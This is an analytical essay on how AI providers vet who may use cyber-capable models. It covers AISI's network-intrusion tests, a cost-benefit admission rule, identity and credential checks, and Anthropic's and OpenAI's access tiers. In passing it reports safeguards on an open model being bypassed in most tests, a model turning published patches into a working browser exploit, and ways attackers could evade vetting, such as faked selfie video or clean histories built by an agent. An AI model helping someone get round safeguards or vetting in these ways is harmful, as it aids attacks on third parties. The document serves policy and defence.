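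Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT‑6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT‑6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT‑6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a much easier AISI network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

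Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. But the models had no internet access or human help, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

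The test doesn't show that a customer could use GPT‑6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Approved customers still get some refusals, and real targets can be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the older of the two Astra models on real software and hardware. That model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges and solved none in the top "Elite" category.

But the test does show how much capability the safeguards may be blocking. At the median price, a hundred attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. OpenAI gave GPT‑6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and AISI's results support that rating. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A threshold like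 this is useful for sorting because the developer can define it before anyone knows which model will cross it.

### A rule for admitting accounts

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to give an account a dangerous capability. It estimates the probability that the account holder is malicious as p. Access would produce a benefit B if the holder is legitimate, while a malicious holder would try to do harm H. Monitoring stops that harm with probability d. Only a share c of the harm depends on the provider, because the attacker could do the rest with freely available tools.

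The expected benefit of admitting the account is (1 − p)B, and the expected harm is p(1 − d)cH. The benefit is larger when

p < B / (B + (1 − d)cH)

In an example with invented numbers, a legitimate user produces 1 unit of benefit and a malicious user attempts 2,000 units of harm. If monitoring stops 80% of the harm, 400 units remain. If the attacker could have caused three-quarters of the remaining harm with free tools, the provider's access adds 100 units. One malicious account then cancels out the benefit from 100 legitimate ones, so the provider should admit an account if the chance that it is malicious is below 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

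The provider can use the same threshold to decide whether to open, gate or close a capability. If 0.2% of the accounts asking for it are malicious, the provider can open it to all. If 3% are malicious but checks can reduce that to 0.5% among the accounts that pass, the provider should gate it. If checks reduce it only to 2%, the provider should close the capability or improve its monitoring. Monitoring that stops 91% of the harm instead of 80% would raise the threshold to about 2.2%, which is enough to admit the accounts that pass.

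The vetting process has to estimate p, but H is probably harder to estimate. In the example, the threshold would fall to 0.1% if the true harm were ten times larger and rise to about 9% if it were ten times smaller. The rule is therefore a poor guide to close cases. It is more useful for showing which estimates matter and for catching policies that make sense only under absurd assumptions. It also leaves out accidental damage an agent may do while working for a legitimate user, which the provider should subtract from B.

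### How free models weaken the case for a gate

The value of c depends mostly on open-weight models, because an attacker can run them without an account. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the threshold moves a long way as c falls:

| Share of harm that free tools can't deliver (c) | Harm added by one malicious account | Admit if the chance of malice is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.25% |
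| 0.25 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 20% |

If 3% of the accounts requesting a capability are malicious, gating it makes sense when c is 0.25, but when c is 0.05 the provider might as well open it to everyone.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer model, GLM‑5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. Price won't hold attackers back either. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4‑Pro, though it was also weaker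 on that test.

For some tasks, c is already low. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM‑5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read files on a victim's computer as soon as they opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases. A provider that refuses to turn published fixes into exploits therefore doesn't deny attackers much.

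GLM‑5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if its own safeguards look better. But AISI had a similar experience with other open models, whose safeguards barely hindered its tests.

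For an attack like the one on Zero Energy, c is probably still close to 1. GPT‑5.6 Sol failed that test, and GLM‑5.3 is roughly level with closed models from well before Sol's release. If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, one could match GPT‑6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in 2026. Restricting this capability may therefore give defenders about half a year, and whatever they fix in that time permanently reduces H.

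Open-weight developers can also choose to keep c higher. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The reduction may not last, because other people can retrain an open model, but it suggests that c won't necessarily fall with every release.

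Free tools also help defenders, which can reverse the argument, because B should count only the benefit defenders can't get elsewhere. If open models provide three-quarters of the benefit as well as three-quarters of the harm, the threshold in the example drops from 1% back to 0.25%, the same as if free tools didn't exist. Wrongly admitting or refusing someone would matter less, but the case for admitting people would be no stronger. Free models weaken the case for a gate only if attackers can switch to them more easily than defenders can. This seems likely where a company forbids its staff to use Chinese models, since criminals have no such rules. It is less likely where defenders want to keep their data private, because they can run an open model on their own machines.

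### Can harm and benefit share one scale?

The rule uses only the ratio of H to B, and every admission policy implies some limit on that ratio. With the example's values for monitoring and free tools, a provider that admits a group in which 2% are malicious is acting as if an attacker does less than 980 times as much harm as a legitimate user does good. Some people will object that a patched server and a hospital that can't treat patients are not different amounts of the same thing, so no formula should trade one for the other. But a provider makes that trade whenever it decides whether to admit a group, even if it never writes the number down.

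The objection is stronger when it concerns who bears the harm, because the benefits go mainly to the provider and its customers, while the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. H is also an average, so it can obscure a small chance of catastrophe. It is 2,000 whether every attacker does 2,000 units of damage or one in a million does two billion and the rest do none. Few governments would treat these cases alike, as the rule does.

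Under MAIAM, a regulator can avoid the comparison by setting a maximum tolerable risk, R<sub>max</sub>. Access can then widen until the expected harm reaches that limit. The formula leaves out benefits, but they still influence the choice of R<sub>max</sub>, because the only reason to tolerate any risk is that access does some good. If the regulator set the limit at 1 unit of expected harm per account, the example would again give a threshold of 1%.

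The two methods give different results when the ceiling applies to all accounts together. Suppose 0.5% of approved accounts are malicious and each adds 100 units of harm. The admission rule would accept 10,000 such accounts, because about 9,950 units of benefit outweigh 5,000 of harm, and would keep accepting more. A total ceiling of 1,000 units of harm would stop at 2,000 accounts. That ceiling is too strict for exploits against flaws that already have patches, since victims can usually recover and defenders lose a lot from being shut out. It makes far more sense for help with biological weapons, where a single success could kill a great many people and no amount of benefit to researchers would make up for it.

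## Deciding which accounts qualify

To apply an admission threshold such as 1%, a provider needs evidence that honest applicants can produce more easily than attackers can. The kinds of evidence providers collect differ a lot in how well they distinguish the two groups and how much they burden honest applicants.

### Government ID and a live selfie

Anthropic and OpenAI both check individuals through Persona, an identity-checking company. The applicant photographs an original government ID and may have to take a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. The check takes most people a few minutes and requires them to give up some privacy.

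The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules that federal agencies follow for such checks. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require the checker to work out which single person the applicant claims to be, confirm that the document is genuine and accurate, and confirm that it belongs to the person presenting it. NIST grades the result by identity assurance level. A companion volume on logins, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), defines authentication assurance levels, which grade how sure a service can be that the person logging in controls the account.

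| Level | Identity assurance | Authentication assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of identity evidence, with its details checked against a reliable source | One factor, such as a password |
| 2 | Two pieces of evidence, or one with a digital signature that the checker verifies | Two factors, with a phishing-resistant option |
| 3 | The same evidence, plus a session with a trained agent at a controlled site and a stored biometric sample | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off its device |

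A photographed driving licence and a selfie would meet the evidence requirement for identity level 1 only. A passport could meet the level 2 requirement if the checker read the signed data on its chip. This comparison covers only the documents, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe their checks using these levels and may consult other records.

NIST allows software that inspects documents to accept up to 10% of fakes and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Its limit for face comparison is much stricter, at most one false match in 10,000. An attacker may also bypass the camera by feeding an AI-generated video into the connection between the phone and the checker. NIST requires defences against this but acknowledges that live capture and tests for a living face don't stop every such attack.

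Even a perfect ID check wouldn't show whether an applicant can be trusted, because a criminal can hold a genuine passport. NIST's guidelines exclude decisions about whether someone is suitable for a service. An ID check is useful mainly because it ties the account to a person the provider can ban and the police can find, provided the applicant hasn't bought or stolen the identity.

### Company records and professional standing

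A company applying to OpenAI first fills in a form about itself and its planned work. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then emails the company's contact to start a "know your business" check. After that check, OpenAI itself reviews the company's eligibility and suitability. The business check may include official registration and tax records, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*.

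Registration proves that a legal entity exists but is weak evidence of anything else, because registering a company is cheap in many countries. Anthropic therefore asks for more evidence from small testing firms that apply for Red Team Access, its tier for offensive work, and have none of the stronger credentials Anthropic accepts. Such a firm must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. It also needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A criminal could assemble all this, but it would take planning and probably some accomplices.

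Professional certificates are better evidence of skill. Anthropic's examples include the OSCP, which candidates earn by breaking into practice machines during a timed exam. Earning it takes an honest applicant money and weeks of study, and it doesn't distinguish defenders from attackers, since both need the same skill. Company certificates can also mislead, because they provide little evidence about the employee who will use the model. An ISO 27001 certificate, which Anthropic accepts as part of an in-house red team's evidence, shows that an auditor approved how the company manages information security.

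A credited vulnerability finding is also some evidence of the finder's conduct. The CVE system numbers publicly known software flaws, and its entries can credit whoever found them. A credited finder could have sold or used the flaw, but it became public instead. A recent credit in an established testing firm's own name is enough professional evidence for Anthropic's Red Team tier, though it doesn't guarantee approval. The firm can instead show that it belongs to a recognised body of incident-response teams, holds a testing accreditation or has authority to assign CVE numbers. But one credit may be for a trivial flaw, and an attacker can report a minor discovery while keeping a valuable one secret. Credits also become easier to earn as AI tools get better at finding flaws, so reviewers should give more weight to a long record than to a single entry.

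The reliability of a reference depends on who gives it. A client who hired a tester last year can confirm that the work was real and authorised, which no certificate does, but the client could also be a relative of the tester. Under a sensible NIST rule, the checker must verify anyone who vouches for an applicant's identity to at least the same level as the applicant, and record how the two know each other. A provider could apply this rule to professional references too. That would burden the people giving references, but it would also make false references traceable.

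Anthropic tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough evidence, because anyone can make one. The company prefers links to public registries, certification directories and the bodies that issued the documents. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's, which may be awkward for researchers who publish under a handle.

Background checks probably have a modest benefit. They can turn up a criminal record, which seems the most direct evidence of intent, but they miss anyone who hasn't been caught. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic also relies on the organisation's word that it carries out the checks. They do help with a testing firm, whose staff would be using the model on other people's systems.

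OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. In the admission rule, this ability raises B, the benefit of admitting an honest applicant, which would justify accepting a slightly higher risk. It is not evidence of whether the applicant is malicious. The criterion also favours well-known organisations, which can demonstrate their usefulness more easily.

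### Keeping the account in the right hands

This evidence is useful only while the approved applicant controls the account, so both programmes make secure logins a condition of access.

OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for logging in without a password. The key holds a secret number that never leaves the device. When the user logs in, OpenAI's site sends a challenge, and the key signs it with that number. The signature works only for the genuine site, so a criminal who lures the user to a fake login page gets nothing reusable. During registration, the key must also supply proof of its model, and OpenAI rejects passkeys stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager.

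The secret number on such a key can't be copied, which meets one of the requirements for authentication level 3. Applicants have to buy the key and look after it. If they turn off the security settings, they can lose approval and have to repeat the identity check. If they lose every login method and recovery key, they may lose the account permanently.

Anthropic's rules for organisations rely more on credentials that expire. API keys last no more than seven days, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. From December 15, 2026, even the company's basic tier, Defense Access, will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends replacing them with temporary credentials, which a program receives after proving which machine or service it is running on. Organisations in the two higher tiers must also use company-controlled devices and limit what those devices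 can connect to. Anthropic again asks the organisation to attest that the controls are in place. OpenAI requires companies in its higher tier to use single sign-on, which lets an employer cut off a departing worker's access in one place. By default, it also limits API requests for its GPT‑6 Cyber model to approved internet addresses.

None of this stops an approved user from lending the account to a friend. Temoshok and colleagues write that the authentication levels protect against theft and are not meant to prevent deliberate sharing, which very few technical controls can detect. A hardware key protects an honest user but makes sharing only slightly less convenient, since the user has to hand over the key or log in for the other person.

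### Reputation and cheap identities

Payment records, account age and past conduct are appealing because the provider already has them. A payment record shows that the user controls a working card or bank account. NIST accepts a version of this for linking a person to an account, in which the checker sends a small deposit and the applicant reports the amount. But stolen cards work until their owners notice, and a year of on-time payments shows only that the user had the money.

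Account age is an even weaker signal. Anthropic tells applicants who don't have an account to create one, so it evidently doesn't rely on age. Past conduct should be more informative, but its value depends on how easily a user can abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem with a simple game. Players meet in random pairs each round, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past actions. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

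Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent. Players cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rules in the previous round, so cheating isn't worthwhile. But if players can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect 2 points, and return under a new name as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The group can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means newcomers have to cooperate while established players cheat them. An established player who cheats another gains 1 extra point, but after changing names gets −1 instead of 1 when meeting an established player, a loss of 2. Cheating and then changing names is therefore not worthwhile for anyone likely to stay in the game.

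The arrangement is hard on honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. But Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group with a small, steady rate of mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer. For example, if a group trusted newcomers until anyone cheated and then trusted nobody, a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

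An AI provider has the same problem with newcomers, although its customers aren't playing this game with each other. If it gave every new account exploit-writing help until the account misbehaved, an attacker could misbehave and then open another. The refusals that ordinary accounts meet are a form of dues. Identity checks offer an alternative because they make a second identity hard to get. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so someone it bans can't simply return under a new email address. This helps explain how a provider can admit a stranger quickly. Anthropic, for example, aims to decide on applications for its basic tier within two days.

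Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for each new identity. An entry fee lets the group trust newcomers, but it keeps out people who would gain less than the fee by joining. In a security programme, those people could include volunteers who maintain free software.

Even if accounts had permanent names, an attacker could build a good history and then misuse the access it earned. Players in Friedman and Resnick's model don't know when they will leave, so they always have a future to protect. In a footnote, Friedman and Resnick point out that players who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go. An attacker who needs only one working exploit can make that choice, and stands to gain far more than the extra point a player gets for cheating in the model. If a provider offered wider access to any account with six clean months on a $20-a-month plan, an attacker could qualify for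 $120 and have an AI agent send the harmless requests.

A bad record is much better evidence than a good one, because honest testers have little reason to build up serious violations and attackers will try to avoid them until they are ready to attack. A good record deserves weight when it would have been hard to fake, as with several years of credited findings, or when the user would lose something valuable by ruining it.

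Records are also tied to accounts, and honest people sometimes have to change accounts. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held trusted access since April described moving to a new account because the old one didn't support the required security settings. The user said the new account completed Persona's identity check, but OpenAI still refused it access. This is one person's report, and the reason for the refusal is unknown, but a provider that relies on history needs a way for users to transfer it to a new account.

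### How strict does the checking have to be?

Bayes' rule shows how much a check changes the share of malicious users. The figures here are assumptions, since a malicious applicant who passes the check looks like any other customer until something goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them (5%) are malicious. The check passes 95% of the 950 legitimate applicants, or about 903 people.

If 10% of the malicious applicants also pass, they make up 5 of the roughly 908 people admitted, or 0.55%, which is well below the 1% threshold. If half of them pass, they make up 25 of about 928, or 2.7%, and by that threshold the provider should not have opened the programme. With these inputs, the check has to stop about 82% of malicious applicants to bring their share of admitted people down to 1%.

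A provider might hope to get there by combining several weak checks. Whether this works depends on whether the same attackers beat all of them:

| Checks used | Malicious applicants admitted (of 50) | Legitimate applicants admitted (of 950) | Malicious share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that 10% of malicious applicants pass | 5 | 903 | 0.55% |
| One that 50% pass | 25 | 903 | 2.7% |
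| Three that 50% pass, each failing different attackers at random | 6 | 815 | 0.76% |
| Three that 50% pass, with the same 25 attackers passing all of them | 25 | 815 | 3.0% |

Three independent checks bring the share below 1%, but they reject about 135 legitimate applicants instead of 47. If the same attackers pass every check, the extra checks make matters worse, because they reject only honest people. A passport, a selfie and a utility bill could all fail to stop someone who has taken over another person's identity. A provider should therefore choose evidence that attackers would have to obtain in different ways, such as a passport, a client who confirms the work and a long public record, which are harder to fake together.

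An identity check alone could be nearly worthless by this measure. If malicious applicants use their own genuine documents and pass as often as everyone else, the malicious share stays at 5%. The check may still reduce that share by deterring some attackers from applying. That effect could be large, but a provider can't observe how many people it deterred.

The share of applicants who are malicious matters as much as the quality of the check. If only 1% of applicants were malicious, the check that passes half of them would leave 0.53% of approved accounts malicious. If 20% were, even the check that passes only 10% of them would leave 2.6%. A provider should therefore expect a check that works for a little-known programme to become inadequate as criminals learn what approval is worth and more of them apply.

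Repeat applications also weaken a check. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to someone who sent a blurry document. But if each attempt gave a malicious applicant an independent 10% chance of approval, 41% would get in within five attempts, and the malicious share would rise to about 2.1%. Real attempts aren't independent, because reviewers can and should look at earlier applications.

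For the same reason, providers are reluctant to explain refusals. OpenAI doesn't give details of the checks behind a decision, and its support staff can't override it. NIST advises against telling people exactly why an identity check failed, since a fraudster could use the answer to correct a forgery. But it also calls for complaint procedures that are easy to find and use. These matter because providers make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew access from some individuals after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

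OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its vetting measures to prevent all misuse and relies on them together with its other safeguards. This fits the arithmetic, because better monitoring raises the threshold that the vetting has to meet.

### The privacy cost of proving who you are

An identity check creates a record that is dangerous to lose, since people can't replace a face the way they can replace a stolen password. Anthropic's privacy policy covers images of the person's ID document and face, the ID number and the date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. The system also turns the face image into a template of the face's geometry, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports.

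The record also links a person's legal name to everything they do with the model. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists easier tracking of users' activity among the benefits to Anthropic. That tracking could be a serious risk for a researcher who investigates a government's spyware.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* addresses some of these worries. Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies. Anthropic says it collects only the minimum data it needs and doesn't train models on it or share it for marketing. It does share data in response to valid legal demands, as any company must. These limits are meaningful, but users have to trust the company to follow them.

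The answer is weakest on how long the data is kept. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page doesn't give a specific period. Persona says the business that requested the check decides this, and Anthropic agrees that it sets the rules, so nothing obvious prevents Anthropic from publishing a number. An older complaint on OpenAI's forum, *We need to talk about org verification*, quotes terms under which Persona could keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last contact with it.

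Using one outside company keeps passports off the AI providers' systems but puts many passports in one place. ID Tech Wire reports that GAO has warned about this concentration of identity data. The risk is greater here than for an ordinary website, because a thief who stole Persona's records might learn who had applied for AI hacking tools. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected.

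Friedman and Resnick proposed a less revealing method, a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. This is a certificate without a real name, and its issuer guarantees that each person gets only one for a given community. A provider that accepted such certificates could permanently ban someone without knowing who they were. Temoshok and colleagues also allow a service to recognise a returning user by a pseudonym, so strong login security doesn't require a public name.

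Some digital IDs could already do part of this job. A licence app can send signed data that the checker verifies mathematically, and it may be able to confirm a single fact, such as the holder's age, without revealing the rest. NIST's highest grade of evidence includes documents with verifiable signatures, but Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse mobile driving licences and require a photograph of the physical card. Refusal is reasonable for a picture of a phone screen, which is easy to fake, but less so for signed data, which would be harder to forge than a photograph of the card and less intrusive.

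Investigators couldn't trace an attacker who used an anonymous certificate. The issuer could keep users' names and release them only under a court order, but it would then hold a sensitive database. Providers should be willing to accept an anonymous certificate that makes bans permanent where the main danger is repeated low-level abuse, because it would provide most of the protection of a passport check. A demand for a real name is much easier to defend when a single approved user could break into a hospital or a power company, since being able to find that person afterwards matters much more.

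## How current programmes divide users into tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their lower tiers for defensive security work and their higher ones for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission. As of early December 2026, Anthropic has three tiers. OpenAI has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and requires separate approval for its newest specialised model.

### Anthropic's three tiers

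Defense Access covers the everyday work of a security team, such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic opens it to organisations and to individuals, including bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' products for rewards, and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic sets no default limit on how many people an organisation can include, while an individual's approval covers only that person.

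Red Team Access adds offensive work. Approved teams can run penetration tests (attempts to break into a system with its owner's permission), imitate particular groups of attackers, and write exploits and other attack tools. Only organisations can apply, and each can give access to at most 75 people.

Specialized Access is for teams that run such tests on critical infrastructure or research the most severe attack techniques. Anthropic's examples are flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that move money between banks. The limit is 25 people. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

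On Claude Console, which developers use to connect their own programs to the models, every administrator of an organisation counts towards its seat limit, including those who do no security work. A company with 20 administrators would have only five Specialized seats left for its testers. If it goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose their cyber permissions until it removes someone. An organisation can add people later without a new application, but in the upper two tiers they must belong to the team it named when it applied.

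Anthropic aims to decide within two days on Defense Access and within two weeks on Red Team Access, though high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An applicant for a higher tier who qualifies for a lower one can use it during the review. An earlier October version of these rules set a single target of seven business days for every tier, so the target is now shorter for Defense Access and longer for Red Team Access.

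Anthropic bans some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request that states a malicious purpose, though competent criminals will rarely state theirs. The other bans matter more because they apply even when the system's owner gives permission. For example, a bank apparently can't have Claude flood its own website with traffic to test whether the site would survive an attack.

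An organisation can also be ineligible for reasons unrelated to its skill. In October Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that the organisation could be forced to hand over access or would pass capabilities on. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Governments can still get access, and their red teams have a separate route into Red Team Access.

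### OpenAI's Blue, Red and Cyber approvals

Daybreak Blue covers much the same work as Defense Access, including malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for controlled vulnerability research and advanced security assessments authorised by the system's owner. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue. A few individuals have Red as an exception, but OpenAI does not take applications for exceptions.

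The two tiers differ mainly in which models become more permissive. With Blue, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and supported earlier general models, such as GPT‑5.6 Sol. Blue users may also have access to GPT‑6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. Red extends the reduced refusals to GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Astra and the other 6.1 and 6.2 models that Daybreak supports, and also gives access to the specialised GPT‑5.6 Cyber.

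Customers need another approval in addition to Red to use GPT‑6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, so OpenAI has in effect created a third, unnamed tier. The older GPT‑5.5‑Cyber is available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its developer service on February 1, 2027.

A Blue user's access also depends on their employer. If the company has Red, an employee with only Blue gets reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol and GPT‑6.1 Terra. If the company doesn't have Red, that employee gets the standard safeguards on all three. Two people with the same approval can therefore get different answers to the same request. Presumably OpenAI has vetted companies with Red more closely and is willing to trust their staff further.

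Anthropic uses the same model with different safeguards for different tiers, while OpenAI also varies the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone who gets around Fable's safeguards therefore reaches the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. An ordinary OpenAI customer can't reach GPT‑6 Cyber with a clever prompt, because their account doesn't have access to it. But this restriction offers less protection than it seems to, because the general model GPT‑6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network once its safeguards were off.

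The companies also define misuse differently. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy covers security work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond what the authorisation allows. The policy depends more on permission than on a list of forbidden acts, so OpenAI might accept a test that floods the bank's own website.

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Models with reduced refusals | Seats | Target for a decision |
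|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Same as Defense | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, most severe techniques | Organisations, with US government review | Same as Defense | 25 | None |
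| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna, earlier general models | None given | None given |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Organisations | Blue's models, GPT‑6 Astra, supported 6.1 and 6.2 models, GPT‑5.6 Cyber | None given | None given |
| OpenAI GPT‑6 Cyber approval | Same as Red | Organisations with Red | Red's models and GPT‑6 Cyber | None given | None given |

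### Three applicants

A bug bounty hunter who works alone can apply only for the lowest tier of both programmes. Anthropic requires a paid plan and an identity check. It treats bounty research as the hunter's own work if she follows the rules set by whoever offers the reward, so she doesn't need the extra approval that consultants do. Defense Access then reduces refusals on Mythos 5.2, though on the Pro plan she must buy usage credits to run it.

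She will run into trouble at the line between validating a flaw, which Defense Access allows, and developing an exploit, which Anthropic reserves for Red Team Access. Companies often want proof that a bug is dangerous before they pay for it, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof. OpenAI doesn't loosen the restrictions on its newest models for Blue users like her, and Blue barely changed the results for advanced requests in its GPT‑5.6 test. She can expect help with analysis from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but she will probably have to write the difficult exploits herself.

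Anthropic's Red Team Access is harder for a small penetration-testing firm to get than the firm's size would suggest. A firm of eight people might choose the Team plan, but that plan stops at Defense Access, so the firm needs an Enterprise or Console account. It then applies with evidence of its staff's skills and past work, and waits two weeks or more. The 75 seats are more than it could use.

Anthropic first approves an organisation only for internal use, meaning work on its own code and systems. This approval alone is of little use to a firm whose business is testing other people's systems. To serve clients, the firm has to apply again to offer what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. That takes about another week, and each service needs its own approval. Anthropic can expel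 a firm that starts serving clients before it has this approval.

The firm can also apply to sell a tool for defensive work, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts.

OpenAI also restricts Daybreak to internal use but draws the boundary differently. A testing firm may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product or let clients use it, and OpenAI directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. But the firm may test a system it doesn't own if it has explicit authorisation, so a firm with Red could apparently begin a client's test as soon as the client authorised it. That seems the more sensible rule for a testing firm, because the client's permission makes the work legitimate. Anthropic does learn from its extra step what services its models are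 supporting, which would help it judge whether a firm's activity looks normal.

Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access, the top tier. At a power company, for example, most security staff protect the grid, but the in-house red team could have Red Team Access, and a few people who test the grid's control systems could apply for Specialized Access. If the company hires outside testers instead, the testing firm has to apply.

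A company's history with Anthropic may matter as much as its needs. Members of Project Glasswing, which added power companies in June 2026, move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models. A similar company that Anthropic never invited to join has to convince both Anthropic and the US government that Red Team Access isn't enough.

With OpenAI, the power company would probably choose Blue for most of its security staff and Red for its testers. Getting Red would also make GPT‑6 Astra more helpful to the staff who have only Blue. If the testers wanted to use GPT‑6 Cyber, the company would need approval for that too.

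### From fifty partners to open applications

The two companies began with opposite ideas about how many people to let in. When OpenAI expanded its February pilot in April 2026, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed its checks. According to Axios, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. In practice, OpenAI was more careful, and at first offered GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, the permissive model it created for its highest tier, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It did not yet offer the model to US government agencies, but was in talks with them.

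Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on April 7 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

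There is a good case for starting with such a group. Much of the world's software depends on what these organisations make, so when one of them fixes a flaw, millions of people are safer. But this only helps with flaws that a large software maker can fix. It does not help a hospital with badly configured servers, because the hospital's own staff would have to find those mistakes.

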